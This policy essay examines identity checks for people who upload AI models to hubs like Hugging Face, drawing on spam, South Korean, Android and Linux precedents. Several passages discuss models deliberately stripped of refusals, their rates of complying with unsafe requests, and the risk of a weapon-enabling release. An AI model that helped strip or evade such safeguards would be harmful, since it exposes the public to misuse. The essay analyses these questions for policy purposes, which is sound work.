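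The addresses in the spam itself changed more slowly. Spammers kept using .cn addresses for six weeks, probably because they had stockpiled them, then switched to .ru within a week. A hub that checked only new accounts would leave a similar stockpile, because people with old accounts could keep uploading without being checked, and some might sell their accounts.

The effect of China's identity checks is hard to isolate because the lowest price of a .cn address rose to 69 yuan, about $10, at around the same time. The daily cost of registering 1,000 addresses would have risen from at most $150 to roughly $10,000. Russia also announced that, from April 2010, applicants would have to supply a copy of a passport or company papers, but M86 Security, a firm that monitored spam, saw little effect on the number of spam registrations there, according to Network Computing. Russian registrars may have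 applied the rule loosely. It may also be that the higher price drove spammers out of China and the document checks had little effect.

Liu and colleagues concluded that stricter registration rules for domain names would probably fail if only one country or registrar adopted them, and would have to apply worldwide. ICANN, the international body that oversees domain names, could in principle impose such rules, but model hubs have no equivalent body.

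### Pornhub's unverified uploaders

A large site can impose verification very quickly, as Pornhub did in December 2020. After the *New York Times* reported allegations that the site hosted videos of people who had not consented, Visa and Mastercard stopped processing its payments. Pornhub banned uploads from unverified users and suspended everything they had already posted, leaving only videos from its content partners and members of its paid programme for performers. BuzzFeed News reported that the number of searchable videos fell from 13.5 million on a Sunday night to 2.9 million by Monday afternoon.

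Pornhub did not judge the 10.6 million videos one by one, so the figure doesn't measure how many were abusive. It also doesn't show how many uploaders later verified themselves or moved their videos to other sites, of which there were many. Madio, Mitchell and colleagues, economists who have studied the change, describe several large rivals and many small sites that are often malicious and mostly host pirated videos.

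Hugging Face would face a similar choice about old uploads. Most of its usable models come from single-member accounts. Suspending the models of unverified owners until they proved their identities could remove a comparable share of the hub, including models that other people's software depends on. Applying the rule only to capable models would avoid most of this damage, if the hub could identify them.

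### Where a model could go instead

A spammer needs new addresses every day, but someone who wants to spread a model has to publish it only once, after which strangers can copy and share it. People shared LLaMA by torrent and copied GPT-4chan to the Internet Archive, and no check on the original uploader could have prevented either. The person who made a model may not know that someone has put up such a copy, known as a mirror, on another site.

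A hub can search for copies of a banned model by comparing fingerprints and weights, but only among files on its own servers.

Moving to a rival hub may not always let an uploader avoid identity checks. ModelScope seems to fall under Chinese real-name rules, so someone avoiding a passport check on a Western hub might still have to verify a telephone number there, although that check would probably be of little help to Western police. Smaller hubs may require no identification. Some makers of image models already share their work only on private Discord servers.

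Gomes argues that restricting open models without offering a supervised alternative sends people to places where nobody can observe them. His evidence is only loosely related to uploads. He cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million of Nvidia chips, and a Gartner survey in which 69% of organisations knew or suspected that staff were using forbidden AI tools. Both show people evading restrictions on things they badly want, but not how many would leave a convenient public hub to avoid proving who they are. His point about visibility is stronger, since researchers can count abliterated models on Hugging Face and can't count the ones on Discord.

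Uploaders who leave a large hub lose free storage for very large files, a search page and millions of visitors. Much of the software for running models also downloads them from Hugging Face by name. A torrent offers none of this, and a cautious user has no good reason to trust it. MacCarthy answers the claim that weights spread worldwide "in minutes" by pointing to the dark web, where stolen card numbers and drugs are available but ordinary people and companies rarely go.

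### What an imperfect check is good for

Identity checks may still be worthwhile even if nearly all of this evidence is correct. Code signing often failed, but the researchers who measured it started with malware, so they could not count the criminals whom the checks deterred. Of the 188,421 malware samples that Kozák and colleagues collected in 2017, only 7.5% had a valid signature. Some of the other malware writers may not have needed a signature, but others were presumably unable or unwilling to get one, even at a price of a few hundred dollars.

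Even a modest price per identity makes fake accounts expensive in bulk. If the trending list counted only likes from verified accounts, and each false verified identity cost $400, the price one seller charged for a certificate, faking the 667 likes on the repository that copied OpenAI would have cost about $267,000. That is a lot to pay for a day at the top of a list, and only a very steep bulk discount would change that. But a criminal gang that needs only one false identity could easily afford $400.

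Verification also makes bans harder to evade, as long as the hub bans people. In a case from the spam study, eNom, a large seller of web addresses, agreed in September 2010 to act against customers who ran illegal online pharmacies. It suspended about two-thirds of the 1,223 pharmacy addresses registered there and advertised in spam, and the owners moved only 12% to another seller. Suspension hurt them more than the Chinese rule had, since they lost addresses they were already using. An uploader with followers also has something to lose, and can't start again under a new name if the hub knows who he is.

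The value of making a model harder to reach depends on the kind of harm. Suppose that after a hub removes a model, each person who wanted it has a 10% chance of finding it elsewhere. If the model writes phishing emails, the harm grows with the number of users, so removal prevents about 90% of it. If the danger is that one person uses the model to make a weapon, the risk depends on whether anyone finds it. With *n* people searching independently, that probability is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which is 41% for five people and 99.5% for fifty. Removal can therefore prevent most of the phishing but be nearly useless against a rare catastrophe. Determined people would probably also have a better than 10% chance of finding the model.

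Of the four example uploaders, the large laboratory would pass any check immediately and benefit most, because impostors would find it harder to use its name. The university group would need an email from its department. The hobbyist could also pass, but she might decide that her story-writing models are not worth handing over a passport for and share them with friends on Discord instead. The hub would then have driven away a harmless uploader. The impostor is the only one of the four the check is meant to stop, and a domain check would do more against him than a passport requirement, which he could get around for perhaps a few hundred dollars.

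None of the four is the person who strips the refusals from a frontier-level model and publishes it from a new account. That person doesn't need a reputation on the hub, and anyone who wants the file badly will follow a link to it. An identity check would deter someone who is reckless and values their own name. Someone who has planned the release can borrow an identity or use a torrent, and the hub's best chance of limiting the damage is then to examine the file before listing it.

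## The effect on pseudonymous contributors

A rule has a chilling effect when it makes lawful and useful activity so risky, burdensome or exposing that people give it up. For example, the hobbyist moves her story-writing models to Discord to avoid showing a passport, although no rule forbids them. *Real Names and Responsible Speech*, an article on South Korea, China and Facebook, attributes the effect to enforcement. Once the authorities unmask anonymous users often enough and punish them severely enough, people with nothing bad to say also go quiet.

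Good evidence that an identity rule has a chilling effect would show that lawful uploads fell under the rule while similar uploads elsewhere did not, and that people left because they had to reveal their identities and not because of a fee. Jonathon Penney used a similar design in 2016 to study the effect of surveillance. He found that views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism fell sharply after Edward Snowden's revelations about US surveillance in June 2013, while views of comparison articles did not. Complaints about a rule are weaker evidence, because people who threaten to leave often stay. A fall in total uploads is not enough either, because identity checks are meant to deter some uploaders, such as impostors.

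Nobody appears to have studied this effect on a model hub. The evidence below is mostly about people who post comments, write apps or contribute to software, so it applies to uploaders only by analogy.

### Why people publish under invented names

No survey seems to have asked people who upload models why they use pseudonyms. In 2017 Andrea Forte, Nazanin Andalibi and Rachel Greenstadt reported interviews with 23 people who edited Wikipedia or used Tor, a network that hides its users' locations. The interviewees feared surveillance, harassment, loss of job opportunities, damage to their reputations and threats to their families.

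Uploaders could have the same fears. An engineer's contract may give her employer a claim on software she writes at home. Someone living under strict censorship might publish a model that discusses forbidden subjects. A transgender uploader's passport may show a name she no longer uses, and people who make models for erotic fiction may not want their colleagues to know. Habit is probably the most common reason for using a pseudonym, because hubs ask for a username and most people pick one they already use elsewhere. Those who use one only out of habit would lose little by proving who they are.

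Single-member accounts uploaded 86% of the ready-to-use models in the 2024 count by Chakraborti and colleagues. Nobody has counted how many of those accounts are pseudonymous, and many display a real name. One well-known pseudonymous uploader, TheBloke, put several thousand language models on Hugging Face in 2023 and early 2024, compressed so that people could run them on home computers. His real name was public by August 2023, when an investment firm announced a grant to him, so he does not seem to have been hiding his identity.

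In June 2023 a pseudonymous developer, kaiokendev, published a way to make Meta's LLaMA read texts about four times as long as it was built for. Researchers at Meta had found the same method independently, and they credited the post as concurrent work in their paper. Another pseudonymous user soon posted an improvement on Reddit. That improvement led to YaRN, a technique that DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team later used in their models. An identity check might not have stopped either person, but their work shows that a pseudonymous hobbyist can produce something large laboratories use.

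### Where the passport scans go

The case against identity checks depends on four premises: that checking uploaders exposes them, that exposure deters some of them from publishing, that the people deterred include useful contributors, and that losing their work does more harm than the checks do good.

Identity checks can expose pseudonymous contributors even if the hub displays only a pseudonym or leaves the check to an outside firm. These measures hide a contributor's identity from employers and harassers, but somebody still has to handle the passport, and many firms keep copies that hackers can steal.

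In 2011 hackers reportedly stole the personal details of 35 million South Koreans, about 70% of the population, from the company behind the websites Cyworld and Nate. At the time, the law required large websites to register users under their real names, and Inside Privacy's *South Korea plans to end requirements for internet users* argues that this requirement made the breach worse. In July 2025 hackers copied about 13,000 selfies and identity photos that Tea, an app on which women warn each other about men they have dated, had collected to verify its users. That October the chat service Discord said that hackers had breached a customer-support contractor and might have seen the identity documents of about 70,000 users. The contractor had needed the documents to review appeals about users' ages.

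Hubs are also attractive targets for intruders. AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and Clubic's *Hugging Face : les cyberattaques pourraient menacer les IA open source* reports that at least nine AI development platforms disclosed intrusions in October. At Fireworks, which runs open models for its customers, the attackers viewed billing information and some customers' unfinished weights. If Hugging Face had collected its 18 million users' passports, the next intruder might have obtained copies of them.

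A hub that accepted anonymous credentials would hold no ID scans that could leak. No hub appears to accept such credentials yet, so the first premise holds for the checks that hubs could buy today, but it is weaker for checks they could adopt later.

### South Korea's real-name rule

South Korea has the best figures on whether exposure deters people. From July 2007, its largest websites had to verify people's identities before letting them post. Cho and Kim explain in *Empirical Analysis of Online Anonymity and User Behaviors* that the websites used national identity numbers and that most still let users appear under a nickname. A hub that checked passports but displayed pseudonyms would work in much the same way. Online libel in South Korea carried a penalty of up to three years in prison or a fine of about $20,000.

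Cho and Kim collected about two million posts, written between 2005 and 2010, from a political forum where people used nicknames. The share of posts containing any of 34 swear words fell from 5.2% in the 60 days before the law to 3.7% in the 60 days after it, whereas it had risen over the same period in 2006. On a newspaper's forum that already displayed real names, the share hardly changed. According to Poynter (2012), the Korean regulator's own study found that malicious comments fell by only 0.9%.

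The evidence on deterrence is mixed. On the nickname forum, daily posts fell 16%, from 462 in the three weeks before the law to 388 in the three weeks after it, but the number of people posting barely changed. Over six months both numbers rose well above their earlier levels, an increase Cho and Kim attribute to political controversies. *The Implementation and Effects of Real Name Verification Policy* also found a clear short-term fall in comments on Daum, a large Korean portal.

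Another of Cho and Kim's comparisons looks more like a chilling effect. Of the people who posted on the nickname forum in the month before the law, 31% posted again in the month after, compared with 37% over the same period a year earlier. On the newspaper forum, the share rose from 43% to 54%. People who had posted only once before the law tended to stay away, while heavy users became more active. If uploaders behaved the same way, a hub would keep its prolific publishers and lose people who might have published one or two models.

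These results may understate the effect on a model hub. Most large Korean websites had already verified users at sign-up, so for many people the law gave the company little new information. Hugging Face would be asking for names it had never had. A model also takes more effort than a comment. Someone who has spent weeks on one may accept a check that would stop her from posting a comment, or she may have more to lose if it exposes her identity.

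A website can also withdraw features rather than verify its users' identities. In 2009 Google disabled uploads and comments for YouTube accounts set to South Korea, and users got around this by choosing another country in their settings. Cho and Kim report that the law applied only to election forums in 2005, to 37 websites in 2007, and to 153 in 2009, after the government lowered the threshold from 300,000 daily visitors to 100,000.

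South Korea's Constitutional Court struck the law down in August 2012. Lee (2012), in *SKorean court ends law requiring real names online*, reports that all eight judges agreed the law undermined free speech, because people who feared punishment would not voice dissent. The ruling matters as a judgement about rights, but it did not measure how many people the law had silenced.

### Android developers since September 2026

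Google's check on Android developers is a closer parallel, because they publish software. Google wants to "remove the cover of anonymity from bad actors", according to its *Android developer verification timeline*. On 30 September 2026 the check took effect in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand for apps from seven participating stores, including Google's own. Android phones with Google's services now block the normal installation of an app from those stores if its developer has not registered. F-Droid, a store for free and open-source apps, counts such phones as more than 95% of Android devices outside China, according to The Hacker News' *Google sets Sept 30 deadline* (2026).

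Keep Android Open, a campaign group backed by F-Droid, lists what a developer must do to register with Google: pay a fee, accept Google's terms, provide government identification, prove that she holds the key that signs her apps, and list the apps' identifiers. According to Help Net Security's *Android developer verification will reach every install source* (2026), Google will begin extending the check to every country in January 2027. Over several months, the check will also extend to apps distributed outside the big stores, including F-Droid's.

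F-Droid, which offers about 5,000 apps, has called Google's Android developer verification plan an existential threat. Part of its objection is that Google's system expects a single signature for each app, as daily.dev's *F-Droid says Google's Android developer verification plan is an 'existential' threat* explains. F-Droid usually builds an app from the developer's published code and signs it with its own key, so its copy has a different signature. A hub could create a similar problem if it tied each model's name to one verified key, because a hobbyist who compresses a laboratory's model publishes a different file under much the same name.

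Google has made concessions. Since August, students and hobbyists have been able to open a limited account without a fee or an identity document. They can share an app with up to 50 devices, a limit Google raised from 20. Experienced users can install unregistered apps through an "advanced flow" with several steps and a 24-hour wait. Keep Android Open's *Your phone is about to stop being yours* claims that the rule has "no opt-out", which this flow contradicts. More persuasively, the campaign points out in Cybernews' *Google faces backlash over Android lockdown plans* that the flow runs through Google Play Services, so Google can restrict or remove it without updating the operating system. A petition against the plan had more than 318,500 signatures in November 2026.

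A hub could not easily copy Google's 50-device limit. Google can enforce it because the phone checks with Google before installing an app. An open-weight model runs without anyone's permission, so any of the first 50 downloaders could pass it on to others.

Google says that registered apps account for over 99% of Android installs, but popular apps dominate this figure, so it is nearly useless for detecting a chilling effect. A thousand apps with 200 users each could disappear without noticeably changing it. The developers most likely to object publish outside Google's own store, and for installs from there, Google's *Android developer verification* claims only that "a large majority" are of registered apps. Mehta (2026), in *F-Droid's biggest update in a decade is coming despite Google's sideloading crackdown*, reports that F-Droid was still preparing a complete rewrite of its app days before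 enforcement began. The four-country rule does not yet apply to F-Droid's own catalogue, so it is too early to know how many of its developers will refuse to register.

Apple's experience in Europe shows that the later numbers may be hard to interpret. In February 2025 it removed apps from its EU stores if their developers had not declared whether they were traders. Traders must publish their contact details under the Digital Services Act. The analytics firm Appfigures counted more than 135,000 removals within days. Some developers may have refused to publish a home address, but many of the apps were probably abandoned, and the count does not separate the two cases.

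### The Linux sign-off

Thousands of people contribute code to the Linux kernel, and each adds a "Signed-off-by" line certifying, among other things, that they have the right to submit the code. DeVault (2023) says in *On "real name" policies* that projects usually justify asking for a real name by the need to know where code came from for copyright purposes. The sign-off resembles the attestation a hub might want, since it is a short certificate that a named person attaches to a specific contribution.

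Until 2023, the Linux kernel's instructions told contributors to use their "real name" and barred both pseudonyms and anonymous contributions. Linus Torvalds changed the requirement to "a known identity" and kept only the ban on anonymous contributions. He wanted wording that would not cause "unnecessary angst and pain" or scare away people who go by a preferred name. A second document still banned pseudonyms until *docs: Fix conflicting contributor identity info* (Askar, 2025) brought it into line.

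The old rule had done little to stop people from contributing under pseudonyms. *Re: Linux kernel DCO*, a message on the kernel's mailing list, lists a contributor called Newbyte with three accepted patches and another with 22 called Hakurei Reimu, the name of a Japanese video game character. The developers of QEMU, a program that emulates computers, followed Linux in changing the rule. They reasoned that they almost certainly had pseudonymous contributors already, because they would learn of a false name only by chance or if the contributor told them.

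A large project can therefore rely on certificates from people it knows only by a pseudonym. However, a Linux maintainer reads each patch before accepting it and adds their own sign-off, so an established person vouches for every contribution. A hub, by contrast, publishes uploads without anyone reading them. The change also doesn't show how many people the old rule had put off, and Torvalds, who worried about scaring people away, gave no figures.

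### Who would leave, and what a check would gain

The people whom identity checks deter may not be the useful contributors. An uploader with thousands of followers has a strong reason to stay, and the Korean forum kept its heavy users. Many of the people who leave a hub might have published only another near-copy of a popular model. But while most uploads are of little use to anyone but their makers, a few, like the method for reading longer texts, change what everybody else does. A hub cannot tell in advance which newcomers will upload those.

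Whether the loss of contributors outweighs the gains depends on how many people the rule covers. As a hypothetical example, if a hub checks 100,000 accounts and 3% of the uploaders leave, it loses 3,000 people. If it checks only the 500 accounts that publish the most dangerous models, it loses 100 people even if a fifth refuse. The narrow check would also keep most of the benefit, because models such as spelling correctors cannot help with a cyberattack, whoever uploads them.

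Name checks would have a modest benefit. A determined criminal can buy an identity, but someone reckless who values their own name might hesitate. The stakes are also rising. Stokel-Walker reports that George Kurtz, the chief executive of the security company CrowdStrike, said in November 2026 that "frontier capability is available to anyone, regardless of intent, with no guardrails". Kurtz sells protection against cyberattacks, but the trend he describes is not in dispute. Preventing even one serious attack could outweigh the loss of many story-writing models. Chilling effects are therefore a strong argument against checking every uploader, but a much weaker one against checking a few hundred.

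Hugging Face seems to fear broad verification requirements. Clubic notes that platforms could respond to the recent attacks by letting only verified members publish, making it harder for independent researchers and amateurs to take part. Irene Solaiman, who leads public policy at Hugging Face, worries that open-source AI will close up just as it has won wide public support. For now, the company is monitoring its network more closely and shortening the life of its administrators' access tokens.

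### What American law protects

US courts have protected anonymous speech for decades. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Supreme Court sided with a woman Ohio had fined $100 for handing out unsigned leaflets against a school tax. In *Watchtower v. Village of Stratton* (2002), it struck down a village's requirement that people get a permit in their own name before going door to door for a cause. *Watchtower* is closer to a hub's identity check, because the canvassers had to identify themselves to an office before they could speak.

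These rulings restrain only the government, so Hugging Face could ask every uploader for a passport without breaching the First Amendment. If a state passed a law ordering hubs to do so, an uploader could challenge it, and a court would first have to decide whether publishing weights is speech. Federal appeals courts held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) and *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) that computer code is speech, though the second court let the government restrict code because of what the code does. Weights are harder to defend as speech because people can't read billions of numbers the way they read source code. No appeals court appears to have ruled on whether weights are speech.

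A narrow law might survive even if weights count as speech. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that makes pornographic websites verify visitors' ages, which can mean asking for identification. The majority considered the burden on adults incidental to protecting children. A state could similarly argue that verifying the identities of people who upload a few dangerous models only incidentally burdens speech. A law covering everyone who shares a model would be harder to defend.

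Courts also protect people who have already published anonymously. Since *Dendrite v. Doe*, a 2001 New Jersey case, many state courts have required plaintiffs to produce some evidence of a valid claim before ordering a website to identify an anonymous speaker. This would help the hobbyist if a company sued only to find out who had criticised it on a model card. It would not help much against a police warrant, and not at all against a foreign court with jurisdiction over the hub.

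### Fees, documents and honest mistakes

An identity check can drive people away even if nobody leaks or demands their names. Google's $25 fee is small for an American engineer but can be several days' pay in a poor country. Google says that registering an app takes less than ten minutes, but that assumes the developer has the right documents at hand. The World Bank estimates that about 850 million people have no official proof of identity. Few of them fine-tune models, but verification firms may also reject genuine documents from countries they seldom deal with.

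Disclosing a nationality can also have consequences. In 2019 GitHub restricted the accounts of developers in Iran, Syria and Crimea to comply with US sanctions. It restored full service in Iran in 2021, after it obtained a government licence. An uploader from a sanctioned country might reasonably expect an American hub to close her account because of her nationality.

Filling in an attestation takes longer than showing a passport, and an uploader risks punishment for an honest mistake. In the earlier deterrence example, mistaken enforcement cost an honest uploader about $500 on average, assuming that enforcers could collect 90% of fines. If the hub did not know her name and enforcers could collect only 10%, the average cost would fall to about $56. The identity check that makes liars easier to fine therefore also makes an honest uploader's average loss from mistaken fines nine times larger.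 Legal fees would add to the cost even if she won. Hugging Face told the US government in 2024 that uncertainty over each contributor's liability can damage research across borders.

A hub could reduce these burdens cheaply by waiving fees, accepting several kinds of document, and promising not to penalize uploaders who correct honest errors. But it could not promise that a court or a foreign regulator would be as lenient.

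### Sparing small uploads

The simplest remedy is to check only the uploaders of capable models. Hugging Face already applies a threshold based on downloads. In 2024 it said that it required documentation for anything with more than 10,000. It also warned the government that no single measure, such as training compute, reliably shows what a model can do. The European Commission is reviewing its own threshold of 10²⁵ training operations, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Open weights, open questions*.

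Whether a rule covers the hobbyist depends on the hub's criteria. Her base model comes from a large laboratory and did nearly as well as biology graduates on questions about viruses, so a rule based only on the base model would cover her. A rule based also on her changes would probably exempt her, since she trained on short stories. But that training also made the model refuse less often, so a rule for anyone who weakened refusals at all would cover her. In one study, models whose makers had deliberately removed refusals complied with about 80% of unsafe requests, while hers complied with 26% in her own test. The tests differ, but a threshold of 50% compliance would exempt her and still cover most of the others.

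For now, hardware limits keep many hobbyists below such a threshold. The weights of Kimi K3, which was close to the best closed models in July 2026, take up about 1.56 terabytes, roughly fifty times the memory of a top consumer graphics card, so few people could fine-tune it at home. But smaller models keep improving, so the hub would have to raise the threshold from time to time, and officials might prefer to widen the rule instead, as they did in South Korea.

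A threshold doesn't help pseudonymous contributors whose models are above it. For example, a security researcher might pseudonymously publish a capable model that doesn't refuse requests, so that companies can test their defences. She has a legitimate purpose and perhaps a good reason to hide her identity, but the rule treats her the same way as a criminal.

### Sealing the name in escrow

Escrow suits the security researcher better, because her employer and rivals would see only the pseudonym unless a court ordered the escrow holder to reveal her name. It would also protect her better than the Korean system, in which each website could look up its own users.

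Escrow would be excessive for the hobbyist, who would have to trust an escrow holder with her passport details to share a model that writes stories. It also leaves the most vulnerable people unprotected. An uploader who fears her own government may stay away even if the holder never reveals a name, because people are deterred by what they expect to happen. An anonymous credential would reassure her more, but nobody could then trace her.

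### Borrowing somebody else's name

Under a vouching scheme, an organisation with a reputation to protect would take responsibility for an uploader. Linux maintainers already do something like this when they sign off a stranger's patch, as does F-Droid when it builds and signs an app itself. On a hub, a known group of fine-tuners could test the hobbyist's model, reproduce her refusal score and publish the model from the group's account under her pseudonym, so that only the group would need to prove its identity.

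The hobbyist could probably find such a group, because she has years of uploads. A newcomer with no contacts could not, nor could someone whose work the established groups disliked. The volunteers could check a story-writing model in an afternoon, but none of them could confidently say what a capable model can reveal about viruses, and all of them could lose their standing over a mistake. Most groups would sensibly refuse to vouch for the security researcher's model, so vouching works worst for the uploads that most concern a hub.

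### Trusting a long record

A hub could accept a lasting pseudonym instead of a legal name. The hobbyist could sign every model with the same key, and the hub would give her more freedom as her record of accurate statements grew. This would add no burden for her and would protect her from everyone who might expose her. Kang and colleagues found that the creators they interviewed already judged each other by their standing in their communities.

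"Known identity" is a vague standard, however. When the developers of OpenWrt, a system for internet routers, debated the Linux change, one asked, "Known to whom, and to what degree?" Paul D (2024), in *here we are again*, quotes this objection to dispute it, but a hub would need an answer. The hub could define a known identity by facts it can check, such as two years of uploads and no false test scores.

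A patient attacker can meet such a standard. Someone using the name Jia Tan spent more than two years contributing to XZ Utils, a compression program included in many Linux systems, and became one of its maintainers. In March 2024 an engineer discovered that Jia Tan had hidden a backdoor in the program. Many security experts suspected that a government was responsible. A government could also have supplied a convincing passport, so an identity check might have failed too. Still, a long record shows only that an account has behaved well so far, and the threat of losing the account would not deter someone planning a single catastrophic upload.

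A threshold that takes account of what the hobbyist changed, together with her own signing key, would remove nearly all her burden. The hub would lose little, because her model poses little danger and anyone can repeat her test. The security researcher's options are harder. She must give her name to an escrow holder, persuade a group to risk its reputation for her, or keep the model off the hub. If she keeps it off, companies that would have tested their defences with it will have to find another model.
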